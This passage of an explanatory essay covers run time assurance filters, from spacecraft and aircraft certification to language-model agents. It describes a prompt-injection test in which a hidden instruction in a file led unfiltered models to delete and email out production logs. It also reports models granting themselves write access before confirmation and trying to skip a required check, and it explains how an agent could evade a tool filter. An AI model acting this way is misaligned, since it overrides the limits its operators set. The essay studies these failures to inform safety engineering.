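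However, a filter needs something simple to check, and many uses of machine learning do not provide it. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the example of perception in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily handle. If a network reports that a runway is clear, no short formula can check whether it is right. A regulator also has to consider hazards nobody wrote into the filter, such as the jet wash in Have Leash, and the quality of the training matters for those.

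EASA suggests that AI tools used by approved organisations, such as an engineer's analysis program, may need no qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". A filter checks a network's commands in a similar way, but EASA does not extend this exemption to systems that fly the aircraft. The difference has a reasonable basis, because someone who rejects a tool's output can spend another day on the work, whereas a filter that rejects a command has to find a safe one within milliseconds.

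Designers can also combine the approaches. ARP4754, the civil guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets them develop one part of a function to a lower level of rigour if an independent part, developed to a higher level, protects against the same failure. If that failure would be catastrophic and the protecting part is at level A, the other part can go down to level C but no lower. A level A filter could therefore bring a network down to the highest level that the SAE and EUROCAE draft permits. The network would still need learning assurance, though less than at level A. The designers would also have to show that the filter and the network are independent, which is hard if both use the same position report. They could not use this route for Hobbs's controllers until the second issue covers reinforcement learning.

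### From simulation to orbit

Spacecraft do not go through airworthiness certification. In 2026, Hobbs and colleagues set out a framework for building evidence for them, with much more attention to the network. Testing begins on the ground, where the network controls first a textbook model of the spacecraft and then a detailed simulation. Next, the network runs on the flight processor, connected to a simulator. Engineers then add real parts, such as the board that drives the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite. Drones or robotic arms can then imitate the satellite's motion before the network goes to orbit.

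Every stage is closed-loop, so the network's commands change what it observes next. Traditional spacecraft tests often replay recorded data. Replay shows that the software runs on the processor, but a network that overcorrects a little more at each step could pass, because its commands don't change the recorded data.

In flight, an "AI watchdog" works alongside the filter. The paper's watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that engineers fit to simulation data before the flight. It relates activity in the network's inner layers to a measure of performance. It also gives an outlier score, which rises when the situation is unlike those in the simulations and BetterNet's predictions are less reliable.

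Hobbs and colleagues tried the framework on a CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox, in low Earth orbit. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It gave the satellite's ordinary controller a series of orientations to reach, rather than driving the wheels itself.

The team ran thousands of tests on the simple model, ten with the flight processor and eight with the added hardware. They skipped the robotic stage because the task involved no perception. The processor tests showed that the commanded orientations were calculated incorrectly and that the network issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. A filter would not have fixed either fault, since a satellite can stay within every safety limit while pointing the wrong way.

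In orbit, the network tracked the chosen direction until the Sun came near it, then turned the sensor away and kept the Sun outside the 45-degree limit. The satellite's orientation typically stayed within 5 degrees of the ground-test results, with the largest gaps just after big turns. The team ran those comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The comparisons therefore show that the simulators were accurate, which a filter's designers also need to know, but they are not forecasts.

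About 1,250 seconds into the test, the network stopped meeting the 30-degree pointing requirement because it was avoiding the Sun. When the team ran the watchdog on the mission data, the performance it predicted for the network began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. That warning is useful to an operator, but this was a mild test of the watchdog because the network was correctly putting Sun avoidance ahead of pointing. If the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the chosen direction, no orientation can meet both requirements, and engineers can calculate the Sun's position years ahead. The outlier score stayed low throughout, so the flight didn't show how the watchdog behaves in an unfamiliar situation, where operators would need it most.

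The paper leaves the filter's performance to future work, so the orbital results are evidence about the network and the simulators rather than about run time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues also explain that an active set invariance filter needs access to low-level commands such as thrust or torque. When a network outputs only target orientations, as this one did, engineers have to use a switching filter or adjust the targets before the ordinary controller receives them. These methods tend to intervene more than necessary and can enforce fewer kinds of constraint. Different companies may build the different layers of a spacecraft's control system, so the filter's designers may not get access to the low-level commands.

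The framework changes the emphasis of Hobbs's earlier work more than its position. The run time assurance tutorial already required some confidence in the primary controller but didn't say how to get it, and staged testing is one way. The filter still enforces the hard limits, and its proof still holds when the network is retrained. Evidence that the network performs well does not carry over automatically, and the CubeSat team evaluated successive versions again. Hobbs and colleagues expect later spacecraft to receive regular updates from training on the ground, and eventually to learn in orbit, where there would be little time to test a new version before it took control. Safety would then depend heavily on the watchdog and the filter, and they write that concrete steps for verifying such systems "are not yet established".

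## Does the argument apply to AI systems outside aerospace?

The proof behind a safety filter treats the primary controller as a black box, so it holds whether the commands come from a pilot, a small control network or a chatbot. In the work described so far, Hobbs does not conclude from this that the argument covers AI in general, and she does not seem to have done so in any talk or interview.

In the tutorial, Hobbs and her co-authors also give examples from outside aerospace. One is the Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots run programs that outside users submit over the internet. Verifying every program would take the operators too long, so a filter treats each one as a black box and changes only the commands that would make robots collide. Hobbs and her co-authors also compare run time assurance to the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on American stock exchanges when the S&P 500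 falls below certain levels.

Hobbs and Li come closest to discussing AI in general, though they mention ChatGPT only briefly, as a cause of growing public interest. They argue that designing a safe AI "may be practically impossible" and that engineers should aim for safe use of AI instead. This aim fits run time assurance, which places the guarantee in the system around the network. It fits less well with much AI alignment research, which tries to give a model the goals its designers intend. Hobbs and Li also retell the legend of the Golem of Prague, a defender of the city that misinterpreted its instructions, to warn against believing that people can anticipate every scenario. The warning applies equally to the people who write a filter's rules.

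Other researchers draw the comparison with AI systems outside aerospace. *GURU* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents for engineering work, cites Hobbs's spacecraft research as a precedent for letting an unverified component act only under the supervision of a simpler, verified one. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the Simplex architecture particularly relevant to agents built on language models, but leaves open how to adapt it. *ADMITBench* (2026), which evaluates industrial advice from language models, borrows the separation between proposer and checker but states that the formal guarantees do not carry over.

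### What a filter needs

The car's filter worked for three reasons. Its designers had a model that predicted the effect of each command. Their safety rule, not hitting the wall, was a condition on position and speed, which the car could measure. And they knew that full braking was safe from any state in the safe set.

A company might give an agent built on a large language model access to its files and email so that the agent can clear out old documents. The agent acts by sending tool calls, which are short structured requests such as "delete this file", to ordinary software that carries them out. A filter can sit between the model and that software, just as it sits between a controller and a thruster.

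The agent meets all three requirements fairly well when it deletes files. A delete command's effect is more predictable than a thruster's. A rule such as "delete nothing in the accounts folder without a manager's confirmation" depends on facts that software can look up. If the filter blocks the command, the files stay where they are.

Email is much harder. A filter can check the recipient and the attachments, but the harm a message does depends on how people react to it, and nobody has equations to predict that. "Send nothing misleading" is not a condition on any measurable state. A second language model could judge each message, but it would be about as hard to verify as the agent. Blocking a message is not always safe either, for example if it warns of a security breach.

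Whether the argument applies to an AI system depends more on what the system controls than on how it works internally. The argument may still apply to a very large model that steers a vehicle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex architecture for physical systems that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

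Researchers have also tried applying barrier conditions to text. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) treat text generation as a moving state and keep it a set distance from a toxicity threshold. They prove that the margin holds under stated conditions and simulate the method on a small language model. But the method relies on a classifier to identify toxic text, and the proof can't show that the classifier separates toxic from acceptable text correctly.

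### A filter for an agent that deletes files

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) build a filter for roughly the agent described above. They replace the agent's long transcript with a few yes-or-no facts: whether it is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has received confirmation, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. These facts play the same role as the car's position and speed.

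The filter then needs the probability that each call, made in each state, leads to each possible next state. With those probabilities, it can work backwards from the end of the task:

Vₖ(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′).

Here Vₖ(s) is the risk of irreversible harm within k more calls from state s, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the calls a that the filter permits. V is 1 once harm has happened and 0 once the agent has halted. Suppose a delete call causes irreversible harm unless it misfires, which happens 12% of the time. A controller trying to cause harm with two calls left succeeds with probability 1 − 0.12², or about 99%. The filter therefore has to forbid that call or an earlier one that makes it possible. It keeps forbidding calls until the risk from the starting state is at or below a set limit, such as 5%.

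The bound holds for any model behind the filter because the formula assumes the most dangerous permitted call at every step. This applies Hobbs's point about retraining to software. Baheri and Wei stress that companies replace their language models every few months, so a proof about one model would soon be obsolete.

The probabilities come from logs of earlier runs, so the filter allows for error in them. The margin is

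β = √[(2/n) ln((2ᵐ − 2)R/δ)],

where n is the number of observations of a call in a given state, m is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of such state-and-call pairs and δ is the accepted chance that any margin is too small. With two outcomes, 100 pairs, δ = 0.05 and 4,000 observations, β is about 0.064, so each probability could be off by 3 percentage points. With 40 observations it could be off by 32. If a pair has fewer observations than the designers required in advance, the filter assumes the worst outcome the call could have.

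That last rule made the difference in a test where the logs came from an agent that never did anything harmful. A filter that treated the logged frequencies as accurate certified zero risk, but an adversarial controller then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked the dangerous calls even though the logs contained none, and it forbade only 4.2% of the state-and-call pairs.

They then put language models of three sizes behind the same filter and ran each one 150 times. In 39 of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out, an attack called prompt injection. The table gives the results for the scripted agent and for the models at their least random setting.

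| Controller | Harmful runs without filter | Harmful runs with filter | Successful runs without filter | Successful runs with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The middle model did better with the filter because, without it, the model had been giving itself write access before asking for confirmation. When the filter blocked that call and prompted the model again, it got the confirmation. *Soteria* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a language model cancelling a reservation tried to skip a required check. The filter blocked the call and listed the available actions, and the model corrected itself.

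Baheri and Wei's filter allowed no harm in 1,050 runs across all seven controllers they tested. By the same arithmetic that RAND applied to cars, the average rate of harm is below 0.29% with 95% confidence. Stronger assurance has to come from the certificate, which depends on the yes-or-no facts capturing everything relevant. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. A more capable agent might write a script that deletes files when somebody else runs it, and a filter that treats this as an ordinary "write" would not account for the deletion.

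Baheri and Wei quantify this kind of error. If earlier history can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of η, the bound on risk over T calls rises by up to Tη/2. Over ten calls, an η of 0.01 would use up the 5% budget. Their test for such effects detected the problem when they removed the confirmation fact. It found nothing with all the facts in place, but chance alone could produce measured differences of up to about 0.2 in that test, so it could easily miss one of 0.01. They say the test can refute a set of facts but never certify one.

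### When stopping is not safe

Baheri and Wei's fallback is to halt and hand over to a human, which they assume is always possible and safe. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues object that an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act. They trained a filter that detects danger and chooses a way out of it.

In one of their tests, a shopping agent had to get a cart under $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. The cart has a safe set much like the car's. With r removals left, the agent can still succeed only if the total, minus the r most expensive items, is no more than $50. If a $120 cart's most expensive item costs $40 and the agent has one removal left, it can't meet the budget, even before checkout. One unfiltered model used its removals on cheaper items and ended over budget. The trained filter succeeded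 from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training for the task, also succeeded from seven.

In a driving simulation where the filter did all the steering from text descriptions, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the simulator's state failed in 13.2%. Pandya and colleagues also had the filter supervise other models and compared it with a guard that could only stop. That guard had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened. The car reached its goal no more often with that guard than with none.

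This filter provides a fallback but lacks what made Hobbs's argument attractive, because it is itself a language model with a billion parameters that nobody has verified. It detected only 56% of the driving actions that caused a failure, because it overestimated its ability to recover. It also needs a simulator that reliably identifies unsafe outcomes, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for agents have none.

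### Guaranteed safe AI

The closest proposal in AI safety research is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. In the car example, the world model would be the equations of motion, the specification would be the rule about the wall, and the verifier would produce the proof that the car never leaves the safe set.

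The proposal is broader than Hobbs's because its verifier may examine the AI system itself, whereas Hobbs verifies only the filter. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope to cover general-purpose AI, so their world models might have to describe biology or a computer network as well as a vehicle's motion. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which set out to build a "gatekeeper" that checks what other AI systems do. In February 2026 Justice Sefas gave a talk in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, *Synthesizing Gatekeepers for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, on gatekeepers for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produces Hobbs's controllers.

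Andrew Dickson made the case against in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe it correctly, a problem the car with weak brakes shows on a small scale. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, involve systems too complex to model, and nobody could measure their starting conditions precisely enough to predict the result.

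Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantee is relative to the model. They answer that the model need not be exact. It can include uncertainty, even where nobody can assign a probability, and the proof can cover every possibility the model allows. Robust filters do this when they assume the worst braking within stated bounds.

The reply is convincing where engineers can set bounds that are both true and reasonably tight, as they can for brakes or file permissions. A true bound on how a person will react to an email would have to allow almost any reaction, so the only provably safe policy might be to send nothing. Baheri and Wei show that a filter that permits only halting meets any risk budget, and they call it "safe and useless".

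### Evidence for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, do not offer proofs of this kind. Some publish risk reports, in which they use several kinds of evidence to argue that a model is unlikely to cause severe harm. Researchers have also proposed safety cases, which have the same form as the assurance arguments Rowanhill and colleagues used for the military airworthiness criteria. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments by what they rely on. A developer might argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted to behave well. Hobbs's argument relies mainly on outside measures.

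The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited weakens each time the developer releases a stronger one, but the proof for Hobbs's filter does not. An airworthiness authority can also refuse to approve an aircraft if the evidence is poor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed risk reporting by the developer Anthropic, can publish its disagreement but has no power to withhold certification.

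A developer could still use Hobbs's kind of argument for part of a risk report. A verified filter on tool calls could support the claim that a coding agent will not delete a customer's database, and that evidence would still apply to the next model as long as the tools and permissions stayed the same. To support the claim that the model won't mislead the people who work with it, the developer would need evidence about the model itself.
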